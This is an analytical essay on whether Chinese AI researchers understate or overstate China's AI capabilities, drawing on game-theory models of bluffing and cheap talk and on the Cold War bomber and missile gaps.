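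Some restrictions in the draft depend directly on a model's measured strength. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, its weights), or if its abilities ranked in the world's top ten. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is under the size limit, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten. It would be exempt only because DeepSeek has published it in full. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and would not be exempt, because it is closed.

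玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* defends these numbers on the grounds that they spare companies from guessing what regulators want. But a ranking depends on who compiles it and which tests they use. If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company with a closed model just inside the top ten will have a reason to look weaker to its own government, even while it tries to look stronger to customers.

### Where the argument is weak

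The imagined researcher is right that American controls have responded over the years to worries about Chinese strength. Morrison Foerster describes them as expanding intermittently since October 2022 to limit the compute Chinese companies have for frontier models. But from month to month, other things matter more. Rhodium Group says the November rule followed leaks about a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers, an explanation that doesn't depend on anything a Chinese scientist had said.

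What scientists say probably matters least for released models, which Washington can test itself. It knows less about unreleased models, research plans and how many chips a laboratory can really use, so a frank-sounding remark about those may have some influence. False claims about these subjects are also the hardest to catch. A forecast is even safer for the scientist, because a prediction that China will trail for five years cannot be fully refuted until the five years are up.

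Looser export controls don't benefit everyone in China who makes claims about its AI. They help a laboratory that is short of chips, but a Chinese chip designer wins customers when American chips are scarce. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. Alibaba trains models and also has a chip team, so even people within one company may differ on whether looser controls help them.

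### Weak or strong, depending on the question

Suppose the researcher does want the controls lifted. It still isn't obvious that sounding weak will help. American officials who are weighing a control need to know how dangerous Chinese AI would be without it, and how much of that danger the control removes:

net benefit = threat × share of the threat removed − cost to American business

The table uses invented numbers, with the cost fixed at 2.

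| What officials come to believe | Threat | Share removed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30% | 1.0 |
| China is weak | 6 | 30% | −0.2 |
| China is weak because of the controls | 6 | 50% | 1.0 |
| China is strong | 14 | 30% | 2.2 |
| China is strong despite the controls | 14 | 10% | −0.6 |

Officials who start at the top of the table will keep the controls. Sounding weak gets the controls lifted if the officials are asking whether China is a threat. If they are asking whether the controls work, it may only convince them that they do. Sounding strong helps if the officials conclude that the controls have failed, but otherwise it gives them a reason to tighten the controls. So a scientist's explanation for China's position can matter more than the position itself. The most useful thing for this researcher to say would be either "we are behind, for reasons that have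 nothing to do with chips" or "we are catching up without your chips".

Americans who want subsidies or light regulation also have reason to understate their country's lead, since a country far ahead needs less help and can be more cautious. Many who want tighter controls have reason to understate it too. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and other hawks as arguing that the United States has only a limited time to use its advantage in compute before AI systems can build their own successors, an argument that is most persuasive if the lead is real but in danger.

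Yet someone defending controls may also want the lead to look large, as proof that the controls work. Bessent, for instance, made his remark about China's lag in chips while defending new limits. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued by contrast that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance. This claim about Chinese strength suited a company that wanted to sell chips to China, though it may also be true.

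### The AGI-Next summit

Some of China's leading AI scientists were downbeat at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Chinese model developer. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that recent open-source releases had led some people to think that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates him as saying that the gap "might still be widening", because most large American models are closed. China was doing well among open-source models, which did not include the strongest American ones. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) gives a weaker version of his claim, that the gap "may not have narrowed".

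The moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 percent and called that very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported this as a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic. Both transcripts give 20 percent, though Lin's comment suggests that a less optimistic estimate would have been lower.

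If Lin's remarks were a message to Washington, he chose his explanation badly. He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's, that American companies put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, and that his own side used most of its compute to serve customers. In the table, this is the "weak because of the controls" message, which gives American officials little reason to lift them. He also spoke in Chinese to a Chinese audience, and his remarks reached English readers through other people's translations. The speakers don't seem to have agreed on a message either, since Yao Shunyu of Tencent, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was quite high.

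There is better evidence that the speakers wanted help from their own government. The moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. Tang said the state might be able to improve conditions so that people like Lin had more time for creative work. But Tang did not ask for chips, and Lin did not ask the state for anything. Yao, the optimist, dwelt most on China's need for advanced chipmaking machines. If the speakers were gloomy mainly because they wanted resources, we would expect the gloomiest to plead hardest for them.

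Tang's remark also looks like a statement against interest, which people tend to believe because it can hurt the speaker. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and according to The Decoder, it and a rival, MiniMax, had together raised more than a billion dollars. But the remark probably did Tang little harm, because Zhipu had already raised the money, and investors in a Chinese model company may care more about how it compares with its Chinese rivals. He was less humble about that comparison, telling the audience that Zhipu had been ahead of those rivals on the day it released its GLM-4.5 model.

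That leaves candour, which seems to be most of the explanation, perhaps with some lobbying at home mixed in. Tang told the audience that when users asked GLM-4.5 to program a simple zombie game, the result was full of bugs. Lin called the moderator's question dangerous and said that one wasn't supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. That remark suggests candour, because people following a script seldom point out that they are departing from it.

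Candid speakers can still be wrong. Lin's lowest figure for the compute gap, 10 times, is higher than the 6 or 7 times that Rhodium Group projects for 2027 unless Washington tightens enforcement. The two figures may not be comparable, since Rhodium Group includes all the compute available to Chinese firms, but a listener who took Lin's as exact could have badly underestimated China. Tang worried about a widening gap, but Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap between released models had shrunk considerably by September.

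### Quieter talk about "Made in China 2025"

Governments can also decide to sound weaker. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015, aimed to make the country a leader in ten advanced industries and to produce 70 percent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. In March 2018 the Trump administration cited the plan repeatedly in its report justifying tariffs on Chinese goods. That June, Reuters reported that Beijing had begun to play down the plan and that state media had instructions to avoid the name. The following March, the premier left it out of his annual report to the legislature.

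The government kept spending, and in 2019 it set up a second national chip fund of about 200 billion yuan (nearly $30 billion). A foreigner who judged China's ambitions by how often its newspapers mentioned the plan would have wrongly concluded that they had shrunk. Few people in Washington seem to have made that mistake, because they had already read the plan, and the first tariffs still took effect in July 2018. Understatement works poorly after a government has published its ambitions. China's export list has a similar problem, because it is hard to protect a technology this way without also advertising it. Global Times quotes analysts who say that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it too, and must keep its core technologies from leaking out.

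### Why a strong state may pretend to be weak

In the bluffing game of the previous section, a strong country gained by demonstrating its strength, so its rival could treat the lack of a demonstration as a sign of weakness. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) shows how that inference can fail. A state that expects to bargain wants to look strong, but if bargaining fails and war follows, it would rather face an enemy that thought it weak and did not prepare.

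In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak demands a share of some prize, and its rival can accept or refuse. Refusing means war, and the rival must then decide whether to mobilize further, knowing only what the demand has revealed. The numbers below are invented but satisfy his conditions. The prize is worth 100, war lowers each side's payoff by 5, and extra mobilization lowers the rival's by another 8. The rival initially thinks there is a one in three chance that the state is strong.

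| The state's chance of winning | Rival does not mobilize | Rival mobilizes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 80% | 60% |
| Weak state | 20% | 15% |

If the rival mobilizes, a strong state's chances fall by 20 points but a weak state's fall by only 5. Mobilizing also places a burden on the rival equivalent to 8 points, so it is worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance of facing a strong state above one in five (at exactly one in five, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8).

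A strong state can reveal its strength by demanding 73, which would be too risky for a weak one. The rival refuses that demand 94 percent of the time and mobilizes, and the strong state then gets 55 on average from the war (60 minus 5). The strong state can also demand 37, as weak states do. The rival refuses that demand only half the time and does not mobilize, so a war would be worth 75 to the strong state. Either demand brings the strong state 56 on average. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the strong state pretends to be weak half the time. A rival that hears the lower demand then sees a one in five chance that the state is strong, which is slightly too low to make it mobilize.

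Slantchev's formula implies that strong states pretend to be weak more often when the rival already expects weakness (one sentence in the paper reverses this by mistake) or when mobilizing is expensive for the rival. Surprisingly, they pretend less often when catching the rival unprepared would bring a bigger advantage. A rival with more to lose from being unprepared will mobilize on a smaller suspicion, so the strong state has to ask for even less to pass as weak, which makes pretending less attractive.

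Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Beijing warned the United States not to advance into North Korea, but did little to back up the warning. Its troops marched through the mountains by night and hid by day, and officers could shoot any soldier who moved when an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command thought it faced at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". There were more than 300,000, and they defeated the offensive that General MacArthur had launched to finish the war by Christmas. An open deployment might have deterred that offensive, but it would have exposed the troops to American air power. Some historians think the warnings were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think Beijing wanted to fight.

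In AI, the model fits capabilities that a rival could counter if it knew about them. If one country knows that another has a system for finding flaws in software, it can look for the flaws and fix them first. The model hardly applies to ordinary chatbots, because surprise brings little advantage there. A government that wants its rival unprepared also doesn't need its scientists to lie. It can send delegates who know nothing about the secret system, and they will sincerely understate their country's capabilities.

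### When to reveal a secret capability

States reveal some military secrets in peacetime because a rival cannot fear a capability it doesn't know about. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, weigh this political gain against how much revealing the capability would reduce its usefulness in war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, so that losing one version would not be disastrous, and if they doubt that the rival could find a countermeasure. A state that has only one way of doing something, which the rival could easily block, should therefore conceal it.

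Under these conditions, a government has more reason to hide the flaws found by the system for finding software flaws than to hide the system itself. A flaw is worthless once the rival has repaired it, so the government will keep it secret. The system is harder to counter because it can go on to find other flaws. A government might therefore let its scientists hint that such a system exists but forbid them to give examples. Listeners would find that claim hard to check, since a government with no such system could make the same claim.

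Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends much the same for weapons in general, which is to show what a force can do while keeping the technical data secret. He also warns that looks mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, in plain view, while American ships kept better missiles inside the hull and seemed less impressive. A navy could therefore look weaker than a rival it would have beaten in battle. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, because its crews never practise with it under realistic conditions.

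The balance between revealing and hiding a capability can shift over time. Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. By Holmes's account, both governments had to reconsider what to reveal as the technology changed. Early Soviet submarines had short-range missiles, so they had to sail fairly close to the American coast. Later ones could stay in protected waters near home. AI changes much faster than submarines did, so a government's reasons for secrecy about a model may lapse within months, and its scientists might still be following the old instructions.

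### Strategic ambiguity

A government can also protect its country by leaving a rival unsure whether it has a capability, even when it does not. Suppose a stronger rival would gain 4 by attacking an unarmed country but lose 6 by attacking an armed one. By the same arithmetic as in the bluffing game, the rival holds back once q, its estimate of the chance that the country is armed, is above two fifths, so an unarmed country can deter an attack by keeping q above that level.

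The doubt might not last. Countries that did have weapons could invite inspectors to confirm it, and the rival would conclude that all the others were unarmed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains why armed countries might stay silent too. In its model, a few leaders of weaker states are dangerous types who might share their weapons with terrorists. A leader who displays a weapon risks looking like one of them and provoking the attack that the weapon was meant to deter. Armed and unarmed countries may therefore both refuse inspection, in which case the rival cannot tell from a refusal whether a country is armed.

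The model's more surprising result is that ambiguity can benefit the stronger side. If inspections always revealed the truth, unarmed countries would be exposed, and under the paper's assumptions they would all try to arm. Doubt gives them some protection without the expense of weapons, so fewer try to arm when weapons are expensive enough. If the cost is higher still, every type of stronger power prefers ambiguity, even the opportunist that would attack only an unarmed country. When weapons are cheap, some opportunists would rather know whether the other country is armed. Ambiguity also harms the weaker side, because an opportunist that is unsure will sometimes attack an armed country it would otherwise have left alone.

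Saddam Hussein's Iraq shows how badly ambiguity can fail. Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the regime's last years, according to which Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had none but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Officially, Iraq denied having such weapons, including in a declaration to the United Nations in December 2002. But it had obstructed inspectors for years and could not fully account for its old stocks, so the denial convinced few people in Washington. The United States invaded in March 2003, citing the weapons as a main reason, and its investigators later found no stockpiles. They concluded that Hussein's main concern had been Iran.

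Doubt about whether a country is armed can deter one enemy and provoke another. Baliga and Sjöström mention a type of stronger power, the "tough dove", that would not attack an unarmed country but would attack an armed one it thought might be dangerous. If it loses 1 by attacking an unarmed country and gains 3 by removing the threat from an armed one, its expected gain from attacking is 4q − 1, where q is the probability that the country is armed. It therefore attacks if q is above one quarter, whereas the opportunist attacks if q is below two fifths. A weaker country that might be facing either has no safe level of doubt, because at least one of them will attack at any value of q. The American government's public case in 2003 was roughly that of a tough dove. Some officials may have wanted Hussein gone whatever weapons he had, and neither doubt nor proof would have stopped them.

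Ambiguity about AI could go wrong in the same way, with export controls in place of invasion. A hint that a country has a powerful unreleased model may restrain a foreign official who would press harder against a weak country, but alarm another who would leave a weak country alone and wants to cut off a strong one's chips. Both may read the same report of what a scientist said. North Korea's vice foreign minister seems to have seen the risk of causing alarm. According to an account that Baliga and Sjöström quote, he told a group of visiting American scientists that if they went home and said the North already had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it.

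## The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking them, first in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Both beliefs were wrong. The US government has since declassified many of its estimates, and later analysis established roughly what the Soviets had, so these are rare cases in which researchers can see who misstated what.

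The main documents are National Intelligence Estimates, in which the American intelligence agencies set out a shared judgment and dissenters added footnotes. The estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles relied heavily on the Air Force, which was also asking Congress for its own bombers and missiles.

### Twenty-eight bombers over Moscow

On 13 July 1955, at the annual Soviet air display, officers from the American embassy counted ten of the new Bison bombers flying past, then nine more, then another nine. Bird and Bird's CIA book *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints the chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets owned about twice as many Bisons as they had flown. The 1956 estimate was that in four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States, and at one point the Air Force predicted 600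 to 800 Bisons.

There is little evidence for the usual explanation, that the Soviets flew a few aircraft past the stand, out of sight and round again, though it may be true. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of these estimates, says the scare was "subsequently attributed" to this deception, in which apparently the same ten aircraft gave the impression of at least 20. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) says ten bombers of two types passed six times, and so looked like 60. Kaplan, who gives the count of 28, writes that some analysts speculated years later that aircraft had passed twice, but that nobody has confirmed it. These three accounts of the same display disagree on how many aircraft the Americans saw, and none cites a Soviet order or a pilot's testimony.

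CIA economists who disputed the Air Force's figures at the time suggested that the Soviets might have flown every bomber they had. How much of the error came from Soviet deception depends on which account is right. If the Soviets had only ten bombers, the show made them look like 28, and the Air Force then doubled that number. If they had 28 and flew them all, the error came from the Air Force's doubling.

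### From 28 to 800

Neither story explains the figure of 800, which no Soviet official had claimed. Air Force analysts calculated it by estimating the output of the Moscow factory that built the Bisons, whose floor space they worked out from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, made aircraft in batches of ten and would become more efficient at the rate American factories did. They also assumed that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. A forecast of 500 also seemed right because American planners had calculated that the Soviets would need about that many bombers to destroy their presumed targets.

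The March 1956 estimate was more careful than the debate that followed. According to its foreword, reprinted in the CIA history, the Soviets could acquire the forces it described and probably would, but the agencies could not be confident of this. One reason was that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did. That same year Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, held three months of hearings. Their conclusion was that the Soviets already had more bombers in the B-52's class than the United States did.

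Edward Proctor's economics team at the CIA found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory made Bisons in batches of five, which would halve the estimate. The Air Force objected that the team had seen too few aircraft. A simple calculation shows how far that objection goes. If the batches were really of ten, and every aircraft was equally likely to be photographed, each sighting had an even chance of falling in the lower half of a batch. The chance that all of n sightings did so is

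(1/2)ⁿ

The chance falls from 1 in 16 for four aircraft to 1 in 1,024 for ten, so the objection would be fair for a handful of photographs but weak for a dozen. Proctor's team also had a second set of markings that showed when each aircraft was made, and those dates left too little time for the missing aircraft to have been built.

Better evidence came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. Its photographs of nine Soviet long-range bomber bases that summer showed no Bisons. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions that the photographs alone did not settle the matter, since bombers could have been elsewhere. But they were enough for the White House to turn down Air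 Force requests for extra B-52s.

Even so, American estimates of Soviet bomber production stayed much too high until the end of 1957. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons, and kept about 100 of their other heavy bomber, the Bear, in service. Kaplan thinks analysts finally gave up the high estimates because Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, allowed them to keep believing that the Soviets wanted a huge force aimed at America, now made up of missiles instead of bombers.

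### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik that October. Both claims were true, and the United States could confirm them. In November, it estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Kaplan says the Air Force essentially kept the old figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". In December, a further estimate brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file containing an internal review, calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

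In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Although Proctor's team had caught the bomber error, a CIA paper he co-wrote that June accepted Khrushchev's claim as fact. The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1960.

Khrushchev's boast was believable because the missile worked. It was powerful and reliable, and it launched Soviet spacecraft for years. But it was a poor weapon, since its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and each site needed enormous support facilities. Sputnik proved that the Soviets could build a large rocket, and Americans mistook it for evidence that the Soviets were deploying hundreds.

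The number of Soviet test flights should have raised doubts about the official estimate earlier. The estimate gave the Soviets 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, but by the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, went with Symington to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and insisted that the Soviets must have carried out many more tests, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready. Lanphier was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but the error was in the estimate. A committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It guessed that his informants had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

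### The spread of estimates

The table shows how many operational Soviet ICBM launchers each party expected by mid-1961, except that the middle figure in the last row is for September 1961.

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | about 50 | between the other two | about 200 |
| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 |
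| September 1961 | joined the majority | 10–25 | about 50 |

The actual number in mid-1961 was still four.

The first row comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which shows that the agencies disagreed much less about 1961 than about later years. The Air Force expected 880 launchers by mid-1964, but in August 1960 most agencies agreed that the Soviets had only about ten ICBMs in place. The missile gap was therefore mostly a forecast, although politicians often spoke of it as a fact.

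The services' estimates matched their interests. The Air Force gave high estimates, and a large Soviet missile force would justify more of the missiles and bombers it operated. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and they gave low ones. The low estimates were closer to the truth, but not necessarily because the methods behind them were better. The Navy may have been right only because it tended to guess low, since its head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

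Budget interests explain why the estimates differed better than they explain why they were so wrong. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its August 1960 forecast was more than 12 times too high. Its analysts shared the Air Force's assumptions about Soviet aims, as did Team B, the outside panel that reviewed the CIA's work in 1976. Outsiders could not easily correct for bias either. Strategists at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with as few as 150 Soviet missiles. They thought this number was cautious because they received only the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies expected 50.

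Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a note of February 1961 that American intelligence was on reasonably firm ground about Soviet missile tests, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no figures, and gave them only because the threat was so serious. This is a hard problem for government advisers, because officials press hardest for a number when the danger is greatest, whether or not the evidence can support one.

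### Photographs and a spy

For years the best evidence against the missile gap was that nobody could find the missiles. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst who worked with Proctor, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose work should have left traces. The Air Force answered that the United States had not looked everywhere. Two intelligence generals at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

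Apart from the monasteries, the Air Force's answer was reasonable while the United States had seen little of the Soviet Union. Suppose the Soviets had 200 launchers, in 25 groups of eight. If American cameras had covered only a twentieth of the likely areas, the chance of missing all 25 groups would have been more than a quarter (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). If they had covered half, they should have found about 12 groups.

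Satellites provided that coverage. In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, a secret American photographic satellite, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), by September 1961 the United States had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain ICBM sites. It had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, some of them still under construction.

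A human source helped explain the photographs. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM force hardly existed, though the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. The Americans had to take his word on trust, as they did Khrushchev's. His account carried weight because it agreed with other evidence, but two CIA historians in Bird and Bird's volume write that it was not enough by itself to disprove the gap.

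Some of that evidence concerned a disaster that Moscow had covered up. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at the test range and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow radio said he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range and a three-month halt in testing, and gradually worked out what had happened. They also learned that the Soviets were developing a new ICBM. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies concluded that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. They put the Soviet force at that time at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

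### Why Eisenhower kept quiet

In a letter he gave President Eisenhower in August 1958, Symington wrote that the president's own intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's informants could not know everything senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2, or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests.

The U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace. In October 1956 Eisenhower feared that world opinion would call them "provocative and unjustified", according to the agency's history of the programme (CIA, 1992). Soviet radar had tracked the aircraft from the start and Moscow had protested privately, so he was keeping the secret more from Congress and the public than from Moscow. In November 1956 the CIA began to give out lower figures for Bison production without naming their source. According to a museum page titled *Metz, France*, the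 controversy continued because the CIA had to protect that source.

On missiles, Eisenhower was hampered by incomplete evidence as well as secrecy. The U-2 had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to several suspected sites, including Plesetsk, where the Soviets were building an ICBM complex. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap partly because he had asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap and had learned how many false assumptions went into it. That was a good reason to be sceptical, but it would not have persuaded a critic who wanted proof.

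When officials offered lower numbers, they looked evasive. Early in 1959 the defence secretary had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing a week later, demanded to know why "the yardstick" had changed. The new measure was better, and Dulles testified that new evidence supported it. But senators who did not know about the sources could hardly tell whether the measure had been changed for good reason or to produce a lower number.

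### The same evidence in London

British analysts had raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', and often the same reports. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) finds that Britain had access to American radar intelligence from Turkey and the Aleutian Islands, and that British analysts did not inflate their estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet. They also estimated the ICBM programme more accurately than the Americans did. So the evidence alone did not produce the missile gap. Much of the difference between the two countries' estimates came from what their analysts assumed about Soviet plans.

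The British did relatively badly, however, on the shorter-range missiles that could hit Britain. The American estimate of February 1960 implied 250 medium-range launchers by mid-1961, and the September 1961 estimate, which drew on the new evidence, put the number at 250 to 300. The February 1960 estimate was therefore about right on medium-range missiles but 35 to 50 times too high on ICBMs. The British also made decisions on poor information, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they simply had better judgment. O'Daly writes that the British government cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, using intelligence that later turned out to be inaccurate.

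### What Khrushchev gained and lost

Many Americans were receptive to Khrushchev's boasts because they could use them. The Air Force wanted a larger budget, Convair wanted contracts and the Democrats wanted an issue for the 1960 election. But demand for more weapons began before his boasts. In January 1948, seven years before the Moscow air display, a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman wanted.

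Khrushchev's boasts seem to have won him little. Around the time of his claim of mass production, he demanded a new settlement in Berlin within six months, but he let the deadline pass when the NATO allies held together. Meanwhile, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic weapons. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was well ahead by 1961, perhaps by 1959. In mid-1963 the Soviets still had only 91 ICBM launchers. The September 1961 estimate exposed the bluff just as another crisis over Berlin was nearing its peak.

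It is harder to say how much of the American build-up was a response to Khrushchev's words. Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if he had said nothing, and the United States kept building after it knew the gap was false, eventually deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. His boasts did strengthen the case for more missiles, which made it harder for Eisenhower to argue against them. Khrushchev ended up with a small force facing a larger American one.

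Leaders and armed services made nearly all of these claims, while scientists and engineers mainly advised on how to interpret the evidence. In August 1959, a panel of American missile experts correctly concluded from the slow pace of tests that the Soviets did not have a crash programme, but it still thought they could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Soviet engineers knew how awkward their missile was but had no chance to discuss it with foreign colleagues. The two gaps therefore show what can happen when a leader boasts in public, but not how an engineer would have answered a direct question in private.

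### Is there a false AI gap?

Some people think Washington is now making a similar mistake about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have exaggerated the Chinese threat to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a proposed Californian law on safety testing would let China take the lead.

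Transformer also argues that the Chinese government is not racing for AGI. China's main AI plan is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI, while its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one national effort, as a state AGI programme would probably require. The article discloses that its publisher's main funder also supported two institutes that influenced the Biden administration's export controls. It criticizes the thinking behind those controls, whereas any bias from the funding would probably favour them.

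Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the Chinese advance is real. It puts American models at least several months ahead, and says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, gaps in the export controls and copying from American models. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on them.

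Anthropic has the stronger argument about released models. Outside testers have run the leading Chinese models and found them close behind the American ones, whereas American analysts could not test Soviet missiles. A claim can also be true even when lobbyists repeat it. The Army's low missile figures served its interests, but they were closer to the truth.

The missile gap comparison works better for China's intentions. American analysts knew that the Soviets had a working rocket, but wrongly assumed that Moscow wanted hundreds as soon as possible. Good Chinese models likewise don't show that Beijing has a crash programme to reach AGI first. Transformer's evidence against such a programme is fairly good, though it has the same weakness as Inlow's missing construction workers, because a government could leave a secret project out of its published plans. A very large project would still need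 many chips and a lot of electricity, which would be hard to hide completely.

The two disputes also differ in what people claim. In 1960 politicians said the Soviets were ahead or soon would be. Today even Anthropic, which wants Washington to act quickly, says the United States leads, but warns that the country could lose its lead by 2028. Predictions about what could happen are hard to refute. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives an example from 1999, when American intelligence said Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade. Iran tested none in those years, but the statement was not strictly wrong. A forecast about Chinese AI is more useful if it also includes what will probably happen, and by when.

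Exaggerating a rival's strength can also affect the rival, as Khrushchev discovered when American fears led to more American missiles. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line said the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, and a Chinese participant in one meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

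## When costless talk informs, and when evidence must be shown

Khrushchev gave up nothing by boasting about mass production, and for a time Washington could not check the claim. Game theorists call statements like this cheap talk. In the bluffing game, the rival learned nothing from cheap talk, because a weak country gained as much as a strong one from looking strong. But in many real conversations the two sides share some goals, and then they can learn from each other's cheap talk.

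Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of a job applicant whose experience the employer can't check. The employer has little reason to believe what the applicant says about it. But if the employer is deciding whether to hire the applicant as a pilot or a flight steward, they can give the applicant's word more weight, because an applicant who lies may end up crashing the plane.

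### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows the truth and a listener who hears a message and then acts. The action affects both of them, but they want slightly different actions. In the model, the speaker in effect tells the listener only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, works through the standard case. The truth, m, is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses a number y, and the losses are

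listener's loss = (y − m)²

speaker's loss = (y − m − b)²

The listener wants y to match the truth, m, while the speaker wants y to be higher than m by b, the bias. For AI, m could be the strength of a country's best unreleased model, on a scale from 0 (no better than its released models) to 1 (the strongest anyone thinks possible), and y the strength a rival assumes when it makes policy. A country with a bias of 1/20 wants its rival to overrate it a little, enough to take it seriously but not enough to panic.

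Even a bias this small makes exact claims unreliable. If the listener believed them, a speaker whose model was at 0.50 would say 0.55. The listener would learn to subtract 0.05, so the speaker would say 0.60, and so on. Vague messages can stop this exaggeration, because choosing the next higher message would make the listener assume a level far above what the speaker wants.

A listener who hears only a range will assume its midpoint. A speaker exactly on the border between two ranges must like both messages equally, or speakers near the border would all switch to the same one. So the number this speaker wants the listener to assume, the border plus b, must be halfway between the two midpoints. That happens only if each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

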